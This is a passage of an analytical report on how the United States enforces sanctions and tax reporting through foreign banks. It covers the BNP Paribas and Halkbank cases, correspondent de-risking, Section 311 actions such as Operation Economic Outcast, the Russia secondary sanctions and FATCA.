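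Most of the illegal business was for Sudan, which had been under an American embargo since 1997. Shortly after the embargo began, BNP Paribas's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a bank owned by the Sudanese government, and nearly all the major Sudanese banks then opened dollar accounts in Geneva. By 2006 the subsidiary was managing letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay for goods once it receives the right documents, for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90 percent of these letters were in dollars. Sudan could not easily have replaced this access, but for years the embargo failed to cut it off because the New York banks could not see whom they were serving.

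In May 2015, a federal judge sentenced BNP Paribas to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine, about $8.97 billion in total. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, it was the first financial institution to be convicted and sentenced for violating US sanctions. The bank had moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients, $1.74 billion for Cuban clients and more than $650 million for entities tied to Iran. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* puts the disguised transactions at more than $190 billion, but the federal case was based on the smaller sums.

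BNP Paribas forfeited an amount equal to the money it had moved through the United States, not its profit on those transactions. The plea agreement set the fine at twice the bank's gain, which implies a gain of $70 million. The total penalty was therefore about 128 times that gain. If BNP Paribas had foreseen this, the business would have been worth doing only with a chance of punishment below about 0.8 percent. But no bank had been convicted before, so it had little reason to expect a penalty that large.

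The authorities also restricted BNP Paribas's access to dollars without ending it. New York's financial regulator suspended dollar clearing through the bank's New York branch for one year from January 2015, but only for the business lines most involved in the misconduct. For two years, the bank also could not clear dollars in New York or London for unaffiliated banks. FOW's *BNP ban casts doubt over US clearing franchise* quotes the bank as saying that the suspended businesses would clear through another bank and that it expected no material impact on clients.

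The authorities avoided the wider damage of a full cut-off by choosing a financial penalty the bank could pay and a suspension it could work around.

### Halkbank and the legal limits

Turkey's state-owned Halkbank held the money Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas. American sanctions allowed Turkey to keep buying as long as the proceeds stayed in Turkish accounts and paid only for permitted trade. US prosecutors accused Halkbank of helping Iran get around these limits by turning oil revenue into gold and cash and inventing food shipments to justify transfers. The prosecutors estimated the restricted funds at about $20 billion, of which about $1 billion allegedly went through the US financial system.

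The first defendants were individuals whom American officers could arrest because they had travelled to the United States. Reza Zarrab, the trader at the centre of the scheme, pleaded guilty and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank. A jury convicted Atilla, who received a 32-month sentence. His appeal led to *United States v. Atilla* (2020), an important ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on how far sanctions law extends.

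Like the trial court in Zarrab's case, the appeals court treated a dollar transfer through a US bank as an exported service, which the Iran regulations prohibit. But it rejected the prosecutors' other theory, that Atilla had committed a crime by scheming to keep the Treasury from imposing secondary sanctions on Halkbank. The law punishes people for evading an existing prohibition, and the Treasury had never barred Halkbank from holding US accounts. The conviction on this sanctions charge depended on the payments through American banks, and it stood because the jury had necessarily found that Atilla agreed to move money out of the United States.

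Prosecutors indicted Halkbank itself in 2019, and the bank claimed immunity as an arm of the Turkish state. The Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the US statute on foreign states' immunity does not cover criminal cases, but it sent the case back to the appeals court to consider more fully whether older, judge-made rules gave the bank immunity. In October 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Zarrab (Turkiye Halk Bankasi)* that those rules do not protect a state-owned company from prosecution over its commercial activities. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in October 2025.

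A separate dispute was whether clearing a payment in New York is enough to bring a foreign bank under American law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Why the Indictment Against Halkbank Must Be Dismissed*, published in 2023, argues that it is not. On this view, a payment between foreigners that merely passes through New York has no substantial effect in the United States, and so lacks the genuine connection that international law requires. American banks suffer harm only because American law penalises them for handling the payment, so the United States would be relying on its own rule to create the connection.

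The trial judge disagreed. He found that the roughly $1 billion that had allegedly gone through US accounts, together with false statements to American officials, made enough of a domestic connection. Because of the false statements, Halkbank is a poor test of whether clearing alone is enough. The later appeals concerned immunity, so they did not settle the question.

Even if the critics are right, the United States could still order New York banks to refuse payments for Iran, which is ordinary territorial enforcement. But it would lose a way to punish foreign banks for concealing whom the payments are for. New York banks would then have to detect sanctioned parties on their own, which they failed to do in the BNP Paribas case.

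The Halkbank case ended in a diplomatic bargain. In March 2026 the bank and the US government agreed to defer the prosecution. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026), a law firm's account, links the agreement to efforts to arrange a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Halkbank had to hire an outside firm to review its compliance and may not enter into transactions that benefit Iran. It paid nothing and admitted no crime, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). The judge dismissed the charges on 17 June 2026, and prosecutors cannot bring them again.

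BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion and Halkbank paid nothing, although they faced similar accusations and the sum at stake was larger in Halkbank's case. The comparison is loose because the evidence and proceedings differed, but a bank owned by an allied government can offer that government's cooperation on other matters, which an ordinary bank cannot. Halkbank's agreement did secure promises about future dealings with Iran, but a bank in a similar position may now expect to avoid a penalty by negotiating.

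### The cost to other banks and their customers

Correspondent banks have been closing accounts for foreign banks since at least 2011. Banks call it de-risking when they drop whole groups of customers to avoid risk instead of judging each one. It becomes overcompliance when they turn away lawful customers for fear of penalties. The number of active correspondents fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew, according to SWIFT data in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020). The number of country pairs with direct payment links fell from about 10,800 to 9,800.

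Correspondent banking relationships in dollars declined faster than most. ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018) cites figures from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, showing that dollar relationships fell 23 percent between 2011 and 2017, compared with 15.5 percent across all currencies. Euro relationships fell 20.8 percent, so American rules alone are unlikely to explain the trend. By 2020 the total decline had reached about 25 percent, according to the World Council of Credit Unions' *Correspondent Banking Relationships Continue to Decline*.

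Every region lost correspondent banks. Rice and von Peter found declines from 12 percent in Northern America to 30 percent in Latin America. Oceania was also among the worst affected. Small economies are especially exposed. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that 36 of the 50 territories with the largest declines in 2019 had not been on the previous year's list, and that most were small island states or dependent territories.

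Rice and von Peter examined why some countries lost more correspondent banks than others between 2012 and 2018, comparing the changes with each country's economy, corruption and record on illicit finance. The average country lost 24 percent of its correspondents. Countries that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than otherwise similar countries. Corruption was the risk-related factor most consistently associated with losses. Growth and trade helped countries keep their correspondents.

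The number of years a country had been under US sanctions did not have the effect Rice and von Peter expected. Some countries under long-standing sanctions, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents. Others, such as Syria and North Korea, were also on the high-risk list and had shrinking economies, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate.

Sanctions may still have contributed to the decline despite this result, because the comparison can detect only what makes one country lose more than another. If the penalty on BNP Paribas made banks more cautious about foreign customers everywhere, the effect would be part of the general decline, and comparing countries' sanctions records would not reveal it. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary.

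Banks say they end correspondent relationships for commercial reasons as much as over compliance or reputation. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, about 40 percent of banks cited a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third had ended relationships that were no longer profitable, because of the checks they required or for other economic reasons, and about 22 percent cited compliance or reputation. These answers overlap, because a bank that drops an unprofitable account can truthfully call this a business decision even when regulation created much of the cost.

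Smets (2025) points out in *Cross-border payments* that each bank handling a payment repeats the sanctions and money-laundering checks, which adds expense and delay. A bank that loses its direct correspondent and goes through another bank therefore adds another round of checks. Sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5 percent in early 2025, though currency conversion and weak competition also contribute.

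Few countries have lost access to correspondent banking altogether. Rice and von Peter found that most remained reachable through longer chains of banks. They found little evidence that costs had risen over time, although costs were higher where correspondents were scarcer. A World Bank study of eight emerging economies found limited effects on the economy as a whole. But a charity or money-transfer business that no bank will accept can suffer serious losses that are not visible in national figures, and counts of relationships between banks do not show how many such customers lost service. Some of these customers may turn to unregulated channels, where enforcers can neither see nor stop their payments.

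The US Treasury has tried to reassure banks without giving up the penalties. In 2016 it and the federal bank regulators stated that they did not generally expect American banks to investigate the customers of their foreign correspondent banks, and that about 95 percent of the compliance failings officials found were corrected without any penalty. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main reason banks drop customers. It recommended more consistent supervision, along with rules that let banks concentrate on higher risks. Neither statement limited what a bank might have to pay if a sanctioned customer was found to be using a small account, so banks still had an incentive to close small accounts.

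## Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

A foreign bank can usually avoid liability under American primary sanctions by keeping a payment out of the United States. If a Dubai bank moves an Iranian trader's money in dirhams between two Gulf customers, no American bank takes part, and nobody has caused an American to break the law. Secondary sanctions let the US government penalise the Dubai bank anyway. They cover certain dealings with sanctioned countries, people and industries "even where no U.S. nexus exists", according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*.

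### The choice put to a foreign bank

Like the local bank in the Chicago example, the Dubai bank must drop its customer or risk losing the correspondent accounts it uses to make dollar payments. It faces this choice even if the Iranian trader has broken no law in Dubai.

The bank does not commit a crime under American law merely by keeping the trader as a customer, as the appeals court ruled in Atilla's case. It is taking a commercial risk, the size of which depends on what the Treasury has to show and how much access the bank would lose.

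### Blocking, account limits and Section 311

The Treasury has three main ways to cut off a foreign bank. OFAC runs the first two, for which the table uses the Iran rules. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of anti-money-laundering rules, runs the third under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

| Measure | Trigger | What the Treasury must find | Effect on the bank |
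|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | Operating in a listed sector of Iran's economy, or a significant transaction for such a sector | For a transaction, that the bank acted knowingly; for operating in a sector, only that it did so | Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it |
| Limits on correspondent accounts | A significant transaction for a sanctioned person | That the bank acted knowingly | US banks must close its accounts or keep them under strict conditions |
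| Section 311, fifth special measure | Being "of primary money laundering concern" | "Reasonable grounds" for that conclusion | US banks must close its accounts and watch for its payments in other foreign banks' accounts |

None of these measures requires a conviction or a court hearing. The "knowingly" requirement is a weak safeguard because the Iran rules also cover a bank that should have known about a transaction. There is also no fixed amount above which a transaction counts as "significant".

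Full blocking is the harshest penalty for the bank itself. It freezes the American property of the bank and of any company in which blocked parties together own at least half. It takes effect immediately, and the bank can petition for removal only afterwards. Section 311 does not freeze the bank's property, and FinCEN normally publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before the rule takes effect.

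Section 311 allows five special measures. The first four give the Treasury information by making American financial institutions keep records, collect information or file reports. The fifth lets it deny or restrict a foreign bank's access to the American financial system by prohibiting correspondent accounts or attaching conditions to them. Before making a finding against a bank, the Treasury must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General and consider how far the bank serves legitimate business. It can, however, rely on evidence that the bank never sees.

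### The campaign against Iran's banks

On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to close Iran's remaining financial channels. *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* announced nearly 60 new sanctions targets. It also said that every country would receive a deadline for shutting down the Iranian business that American officials had identified, and that the Treasury would act if a country missed it.

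The same day, OFAC widened the list of Iranian industries that can expose foreigners to secondary sanctions. Its *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) added aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology. According to Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), the executive order had covered construction, mining, manufacturing and textiles since January 2020. The Treasury had already added finance, petroleum and petrochemicals.

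The determination is three short paragraphs long and defines none of the five sectors, so a bank whose customer sells accounting software to an Iranian hospital cannot tell from it whether the customer is in the technology sector. The easiest option for the bank is to refuse anything connected with Iran, including trade that the rules may not cover.

Four days later, on 28 August, FinCEN proposed a Section 311 rule against the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, a commercial bank owned by the Egyptian state. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) identifies 103 customers as possible fronts for Iranian "shadow banking", the networks of exchange houses and front companies that sell Iranian oil abroad and hide where the money goes. These customers moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026.

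The branches held about $6 billion in assets and had access to dollars through three accounts at American institutions. FinCEN acknowledged that it had limited insight into the branches' lawful business. It assumed that they did some, but concluded that this did not outweigh the risk.

FinCEN considered having American banks collect information on the branches' payments instead of cutting the branches off, but decided against it. The banks could have collected each sender's name, but that would have been the name of a front company. FinCEN also thought it already understood the branches' customers well enough. The drawback of a cut-off is that American correspondent banks can no longer see the payments of any front company that moves to a bank paying in another currency.

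The proposal covers only these branches of Banque Misr, not its operations in Egypt or elsewhere. This makes the threat more credible, because Washington can carry it out without stopping the dollar payments of one of Egypt's main banks. If the branches tried to pay through the parent's account in New York, the parent's American correspondent would have to take reasonable steps to stop them.

### How a rule about one bank reaches others

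A bank that loses its own New York account can ask a friendlier bank to make dollar payments for it. The Section 311 rule is meant to close this route. Suppose a German bank has an account in New York and also holds an account for Banque Misr's UAE branches. The rule would work in four steps:

1. If the New York bank knows or has reason to believe that the German bank serves the branches, it must send a notice saying that they may not use the New York account.
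2. The New York bank must screen payment instructions for the branches' name, for instance with the software it already uses for sanctions lists.
3. If it learns that the German bank has let their payments through, it must act to prevent more, and it may have to close the German bank's account.
4. The German bank, which does not want to lose the account, starts to check its own customers' payments for the branches.

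The German bank would run checks to protect its account, not because American law obliged it to. The branches' other correspondents therefore end up doing much of the enforcement. The German bank could still serve the branches in euros or dirhams as long as no American institution took part.

The screening can miss disguised payments, because the New York bank only has to look for payments that explicitly name the branches or that its normal filters would catch. BNP Paribas evaded such filters for years by leaving its clients' names out. FinCEN also does not require the German bank to certify that it has complied.

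The proposal would cost American banks little. Pape (2026), in *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*, notes that it would affect every US correspondent bank, and FinCEN expects about 128 institutions to have to act. FinCEN estimates that each would spend eight hours on paperwork in the first year, at a combined cost of about $130,000. The estimate excludes costs to foreign banks that would have to search their own payments and to lawful customers who would lose dollar service.

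### Pressure from a rule that is not yet final

A proposed rule isn't binding on anyone, including Banque Misr's branches, and FinCEN can take a long time to finalize one. It proposed a rule on Iraq's Al-Huda Bank in January 2024 and finalized it about five months later in *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Al-Huda Bank* (2024). It proposed a rule on FBME Bank, formerly the Federal Bank of the Middle East, in July 2014, and *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2016) followed 20 months later.

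The Banque Misr proposal received comments until 1 October 2026. Didit, a compliance software company, still described the rule as a proposal on 26 November.

A bank can suffer well before a rule against it becomes final, because its correspondent banks have little reason to keep serving it in the meantime. On 26 February 2026, FinCEN proposed a Section 311 rule against MBaer Merchant Bank, a small Swiss bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised clients to follow the proposed restrictions immediately, although the comment period ran until April.

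MBaer did not last until then. According to Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA (2026), the bank withdrew its appeal against a liquidation order the day after FinCEN's announcement. FINMA had ordered the liquidation about three weeks earlier because MBaer had helped clients get around official asset freezes, but a court had suspended the order during the appeal. The American proposal therefore probably sped up the bank's closure without being its original cause.

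The reaction to the Banque Misr proposal was quick too, but milder. The National's *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches* (2026) reported on 30 August that the UAE's central bank had ordered an urgent investigation of the branches. FinCEN had written that it knew of no investigation by any other country, despite years of suspicious payments, but its proposal prompted one within two days. Also on 30 August, the central banks of the UAE and Egypt said in a joint statement that the branches were operating normally, according to The National's *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'* (2026). An investigation would harm the UAE much less than closing the branches, and it may have been enough to avoid a wider confrontation with Washington.

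### Golden Global, VTB and United Bank Limited

OFAC used full blocking against Golden Global Bank, a Turkish investment bank. In *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*, the US Treasury alleges that the bank was founded to move Iran's oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. OFAC found that the bank operated in Iran's financial sector and had knowingly engaged in a significant transaction. Turkey later took control of the bank.

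The campaign's largest target was VTB, a Russian bank that OFAC sanctioned for helping Iran evade sanctions (US Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). The new sanctions could do little further harm to VTB in the United States, because OFAC had already blocked it over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it held nearly a fifth of Russian banking assets (ArentFox Schiff, *Blocking Sanctions on VTB Bank and Other Major Russian Financial Institutions*). They matter mostly to VTB's remaining partners abroad, which now risk losing their own American accounts under the Iran rules as well as the Russia rules.

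The Treasury issued a further warning to foreign banks in October. In November it sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and staff, according to its *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. FinCEN identified nearly $15 billion in suspected Iranian activity in an analysis that month, having earlier found about $9 billion in American correspondent accounts for 2024 alone. Both figures cover suspected activity, so they may include innocent payments and must miss illicit ones that nobody has noticed.

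On 2 December FinCEN proposed a second Section 311 rule, against the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited. The bank had seven branches there and had access to dollars through at least three American correspondent banks. IANS's *US Treasury proposes cutting UAE branches of Pakistani bank off* (2026) reported that FinCEN linked 18 possible front companies to more than $775 million in payments since January 2024. The proposal again excludes the parent bank. This rule is not final either, since a 30-day comment period is still to run.

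The two proposals suggest that the money may have moved from one bank to the other. Suspected payments at Banque Misr's branches averaged about $71 million a month from January 2024 to mid-2025 and about $43 million a month over the following year. At United Bank Limited's branches, they averaged about $15 million a month until the summer of 2025 and about $40 million a month after that. FinCEN does not say that the same networks changed banks, and the periods do not match exactly, but we would expect this pattern if targets could find another bank in the same city.

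### Why a bank might keep such customers

The earlier comparison between a customer's profit and the risk of losing access can show how a bank might have ended up in this position. Suppose Banque Misr's branches earned 1 percent on the $520 million that suspected front companies moved in the latest year, or about $5 million. Suppose also that access to dollars was worth $60 million a year to them, or 1 percent of their assets. Keeping the customers would then have been profitable if the yearly chance of losing that access was below about 9 percent. Both 1 percent rates are invented, but before August 2026 a bank in the Gulf could reasonably have thought the chance was much lower than 9 percent.

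In a little over three months, FinCEN has proposed to cut off two of the UAE's 63 registered banks. Even a bank that thinks it is safe has reason to raise its estimate of its own risk.

The calculation assumes that the bank knows which customers are dangerous. Some of the names in FinCEN's evidence were not on any sanctions list when the payments took place. Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, for example, moved more than $29 million through Banque Misr's branches between March and July 2025, but OFAC did not sanction it until July 2026. A bank that checked only the list would have found nothing. To detect a problem, it would have had to ask whether the company's trade made sense, which is slow and expensive to do for each new customer.

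Iran's banks make sanctions harder to enforce by working through private firms known as rahbars. These firms run thousands of shell companies abroad that pay for Iranian imports and collect payment for exports, according to The Express Tribune's *US imposes sanctions on 35 individuals, entities for aiding Iran's sanctions evasions*. When OFAC lists one shell company, the rahbar can use another.

The bank's staff may also have different interests from the bank. Alongside the proposal on United Bank Limited, OFAC sanctioned Omer Farooq Butt, who managed client relationships at one of its Dubai branches. OFAC alleges that he coached Iranian networks on how to get past the bank's controls and told them to falsify their companies' activities. A threat to the bank's dollar account does little to deter an employee who profits from such customers and can find another job, which may be why OFAC named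 him personally.

### What happened to Iran

The Treasury reported striking results after 100 days. Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) summarises its claims:

- Turkey revoked the operating licence of Iran's Bank Mellat in September, and Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's in October.
- The UAE restricted the local branches of Bank Melli, another Iranian bank.
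- The Iranian rial fell to about 3 million to the dollar in late November, having lost more than 60 percent of its value in less than a year.
- Iran loaded no oil onto ships after 25 August.

The licence decisions are the best evidence that pressure on banks worked. They are specific acts by foreign governments that had tolerated the Iranian banks for years, and they came soon after American officials set deadlines. The fall of the rial is much weaker evidence, because part of it happened before the campaign began.

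The halt in oil loading is even weaker evidence about the effect of sanctions, because the United States was running a naval blockade at the same time. Tankers that cannot get past warships will not load, whether or not banks will deal with their owners. Before the blockade and the campaign, years of American sanctions had not stopped Iran from selling oil, mostly to China. Earlier in 2026 the US Treasury was still pursuing the "vessels, intermediaries, and buyers" that carried Iranian crude to world markets. An enforcer that relied on banks alone should expect results closer to those of that earlier period.

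### Payments and trade with Russia after December 2023

Russia is a better test because the threat to banks came without a blockade. Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, let the Treasury block a foreign bank, or restrict its American accounts, for a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base. Unlike the Iran rules on transactions, the order did not require the bank to have acted knowingly, so a bank could lose access to its American accounts over a shipment of machine parts it believed were for a farm.

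In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's "military-industrial base" to include everyone blocked under its main Russia order, including large banks such as Sberbank and VTB. At the same time, OFAC added the addresses of several Russian banks' offices in China and India to its sanctions list, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Over 300 New Russia Sanctions Issued*. This made it harder for banks in Beijing, Shanghai, Mumbai and New Delhi to claim that they had not recognised a sanctioned bank's local branch.

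Foreign banks reacted long before June, and before the Treasury had used the new power against any of them. In the first months of 2024, banks in Turkey, the UAE and China closed some Russian customers' accounts and asked others for more documents. Russian oil companies waited weeks and sometimes months to be paid. Several large Chinese state banks stopped taking payments from sanctioned Russian banks.

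Trade also fell, with Turkey's exports to Russia about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia were about 15 percent lower in March than a year earlier, the first year-on-year fall since 2022. The evidence for the UAE is mainly about how banks behaved, because its trade figures are less detailed and much of its business with Russia is re-exports.

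These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and other things changed at the same time. Chinese exports to Russia had more than doubled in the year to March 2023, so the March 2024 figure was measured against an unusually high base. American officials were also pressing Turkey directly to stop re-exporting goods with military uses. A more convincing study would compare banks that had a lot of American business to lose with banks that had little, or compare the goods that each group financed.

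Chinese exports to Russia later recovered, rising by about 4 percent over the whole of 2024, and total trade between the two countries reached a record of about $245 billion. Traders used smaller regional banks and hired agents to handle the payments. The order did not cut Russia off from its largest supplier, but it seems to have made trade with Russia slower and more expensive, and it may have stopped shipments of some goods, which the totals would not show.

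### Banks too large to cut off

The Treasury has rarely cut off a bank when doing so would hurt the United States. In 2012 it barred China's Bank of Kunlun from American correspondent accounts for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun belonged to a state oil company and had little American business to lose, so it went on serving Iran. According to Israel National News, an Iranian firm later built a payment messaging system partly to work with Kunlun.

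Operation Economic Outcast has followed the same pattern. The Treasury's summary of the campaign's first 100 days lists banking facilitators in Switzerland, Turkey, the UAE, Russia and the Seychelles, but none in China or India. The first round of sanctions did, however, name many trading and logistics firms in China and Hong Kong.

The United States is reluctant to sanction the largest Chinese and Indian banks for economic and diplomatic reasons. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China has assets of more than $6 trillion, about a thousand times those of Banque Misr's UAE branches. Closing its accounts in New York would interrupt payments for ordinary trade between the world's two largest economies. India's largest banks are smaller, but the United States wants India as a partner, and Indian refiners have bought large amounts of Russian oil since 2022.

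The large Chinese banks' caution in early 2024 shows that such banks respond to the threat of sanctions when the customer is minor. But the same bank can risk keeping a customer that its own government considers essential, because Washington is less likely to act and Beijing may punish the bank for dropping the customer. China has already issued an order protecting refineries that buy Iranian oil.

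### Tariffs aimed at whole countries

The Russia and Iran sanctions act of September 2026 takes another approach, the secondary tariff, which is an extra duty on a country's exports to the United States because of its trade with another country. The pressure comes from the importance of American customers, and it falls on a state instead of an intermediary.

President Trump had used the idea a year earlier, in August 2025, when he added 25 percentage points to the tariff on many Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. An Indian shirt maker had to pay the higher tariff or lose American customers, though it had no say in where Indian refineries bought their crude. The tariff could work only if exporters like this one persuaded the Indian government to restrain the refineries, or if the government decided to do so itself.

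A tariff avoids two of the difficulties of sanctioning foreign banks. Customs officers need to know only where the goods came from, so nobody has to work out which bank customers are Iranian fronts. Washington can also set the rate at any level, so it can put some pressure on China or India without the disruption of closing a large bank's accounts.

But a single company gains nothing by complying with a tariff threat on its own. If a refinery gives up Russian oil while its competitors keep buying, its country's exporters still pay the tariff, and the competitors may then get the oil more cheaply. A bank that drops its Iranian customers, by contrast, keeps its New York account whatever other banks do. Washington therefore depends on the foreign government to make its companies comply, and that government can respond with tariffs of its own. American importers also bear part of the cost, which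 makes a high rate harder to sustain.

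## FATCA: making foreign banks report American customers

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) uses US power over foreign banks to collect information. It demands less of them than secondary sanctions, which are mainly meant to deny their targets access to banking. Under FATCA, a foreign bank may keep its American customers as long as it reports their accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. If it refuses, American payers must withhold 30 percent of the interest, dividends and similar income they send it.

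### Why the IRS needed foreign banks

The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income even if they live abroad. American banks tell the IRS how much interest they pay each customer, so the IRS can notice when a customer leaves it off a tax return. Before FATCA, foreign banks sent no such reports. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts have had to declare them since the 1970s, but before FATCA the IRS had little chance of catching someone who didn't, unless a whistleblower came forward.

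In 2008 the US government began cracking down on hidden accounts and took legal action against individual foreign banks. According to the NBER research summary *Efforts to Curb Tax Avoidance Offshore Paid Off, to a Degree*, it also threatened tax havens such as Switzerland and Panama with sanctions until they agreed to answer IRS requests about suspected evaders. For a limited time, people with hidden accounts could come forward without risking criminal penalties.

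*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) uses tax records to measure the response. About 50,000 people disclosed accounts worth roughly $100 billion in total. Annual reported capital income rose by $2 billion to $4 billion, which brought in $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in extra tax. Most of these people began declaring their accounts without joining a disclosure programme or admitting any earlier offence. The study measures enforcement that began before any bank had reported under FATCA, though economists often cite it in debates about the law.

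The earlier agreements helped the IRS only when it already suspected someone. Under FATCA, banks report on all their American customers every year.

### Report, or lose 30 percent

A foreign bank that wants to avoid the withholding takes three steps:

1. It registers with the IRS and receives an identification number to show to American payers.
2. It works out which customers are American, using signs such as a US address or birthplace. If a foreign company owns an account, the bank must also look for Americans who own more than 10 percent of the company.
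3. Each year it reports each American customer's name, taxpayer number and account balance, along with the interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income that went into the account. It may leave out individuals with less than $50,000 at the bank.

Participating banks must also withhold when they pass American income on to a bank that does not participate. Like the Section 311 rule on Banque Misr's branches, this stops a bank from avoiding the penalty by receiving the income through a participating bank.

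Suppose a bank receives $100 million a year in dividends and interest from the United States. If it refuses to report, it loses 30 percent of that, or $30 million, to withholding. The loss may exceed its profit, because the 30 percent comes out of the whole payment. For example, if the bank pays $80 million a year on money it borrowed to buy these investments, it earns $20 million before withholding and loses $10 million after it. If reporting costs $10 million to set up and $3 million a year to run (both figures are invented), the bank saves money by complying even in the first year.

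Congress originally wrote a much harsher withholding penalty that also covered the proceeds of selling American investments. A bank that bought bonds for $990 million and sold them for $1 billion would have lost $300 million on a profit of $10 million. Later regulations exempted sale proceeds.

Johannesen, Reck and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* that a bank can also avoid both reporting and withholding if it stops investing in the United States or stops serving Americans. Leaving US markets is expensive for most large banks because no other country has financial markets of comparable size, but dropping American customers can be cheap. If a bank earns $300 a year from each of 200 American customers, it makes $60,000 from them, and if reporting on them costs $100,000, it does best to close their accounts. FATCA therefore encourages some overcompliance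 even though it requires only information.

Withholding is also an easy threat to carry out, because payments still go through and the US Treasury keeps the money withheld. Payers withheld more than $4 billion from non-participating institutions between 2014 and 2022, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act Nonfilers* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. At the 30 percent rate, this implies that only about $13 billion of payments were subject to withholding over nine years, while American payers send hundreds of billions of dollars of investment income abroad every year. About 120,000 foreign institutions filed reports for 2023.

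These figures suggest that nearly every bank with substantial American income chose to register, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the reports. A payer checks that a bank has registered, so a registered bank that reports badly keeps its full income unless the IRS steps in.

### Bank secrecy and agreements between governments

Many banks could not legally do what FATCA required. Swiss law made it a crime for a bank employee to reveal a customer's affairs, and European privacy laws restricted the transfer of personal data to foreign governments. A Swiss bank whose American customer refused consent could either break Swiss law by reporting the account or lose part of its American income by not reporting it.

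No bank could resolve this conflict, but its government could change the law. In 2012 the United States and five large European countries announced that they would work out an approach based on agreements between governments. The US Treasury developed two versions:

- **Model 1:** The foreign government requires its banks to report American accounts to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS.
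- **Model 2:** The foreign government directs its banks to report to the IRS themselves. In Switzerland's version, if a customer refuses consent, the bank reports the account without a name, and the IRS can then ask the Swiss government for the details.

By the time of Johannesen and colleagues' study, 114 countries had an agreement, 100 of them under Model 1. They included 22 of the 27 places the study classes as tax havens. Switzerland, Hong Kong and Bermuda were the only havens to choose Model 2, and Switzerland signed an agreement in 2024 to switch to Model 1.

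The agreements turned a threat to private banks into cooperation between states, but banks were still exposed to withholding if their government refused to sign. Signing protected them, and under some Model 1 agreements the government also received information about its own residents' accounts in the United States.

In exchange, the IRS gave up some control, because under Model 1 it depends on another government to make banks report properly. It told banks in Model 1 countries that it would not treat missing taxpayer numbers as significant non-compliance until tax year 2020. These countries accounted for 99.4 percent of the accounts without a taxpayer number in 2018, but most countries use Model 1, so the figure does not show that Model 2 works better.

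### Investment from tax havens fell

Nobody can directly observe how much hidden money left foreign accounts because of FATCA, so De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for signs of it in statistics on investment into the United States. If an American secretly moves $1 million to a Cayman Islands account and uses it to buy shares in American companies, the purchase looks like foreign investment. This practice is called round-tripping. If FATCA made such people close their accounts, investment from tax havens should have fallen relative to investment from other countries.

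De Simone and colleagues found that investment in American shares from tax havens fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion after FATCA took effect. Investment from havens into all countries fell by $56.6 billion to $78 billion.

The comparison depends on foreign investors not changing their behaviour for other reasons. FATCA gave a German with a Cayman account little reason to close it, but in 2014 many governments agreed on a similar reporting scheme that did give him a reason. Some of the decline may therefore have come from people who were not American. The figures also do not show whether the owners began paying tax. De Simone and colleagues estimate that if the owners brought the money home and declared the income, they would pay another $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion in tax a year.

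### Who owns the reported accounts

*The Offshore World According to FATCA* combines the banks' reports with tax returns. In 2018, about 1.5 million identified American taxpayers held foreign accounts. The reports covered about $4 trillion, compared with $80 trillion of financial assets held by all American households. The 14 percent of accounts that were in tax havens held almost half the money.

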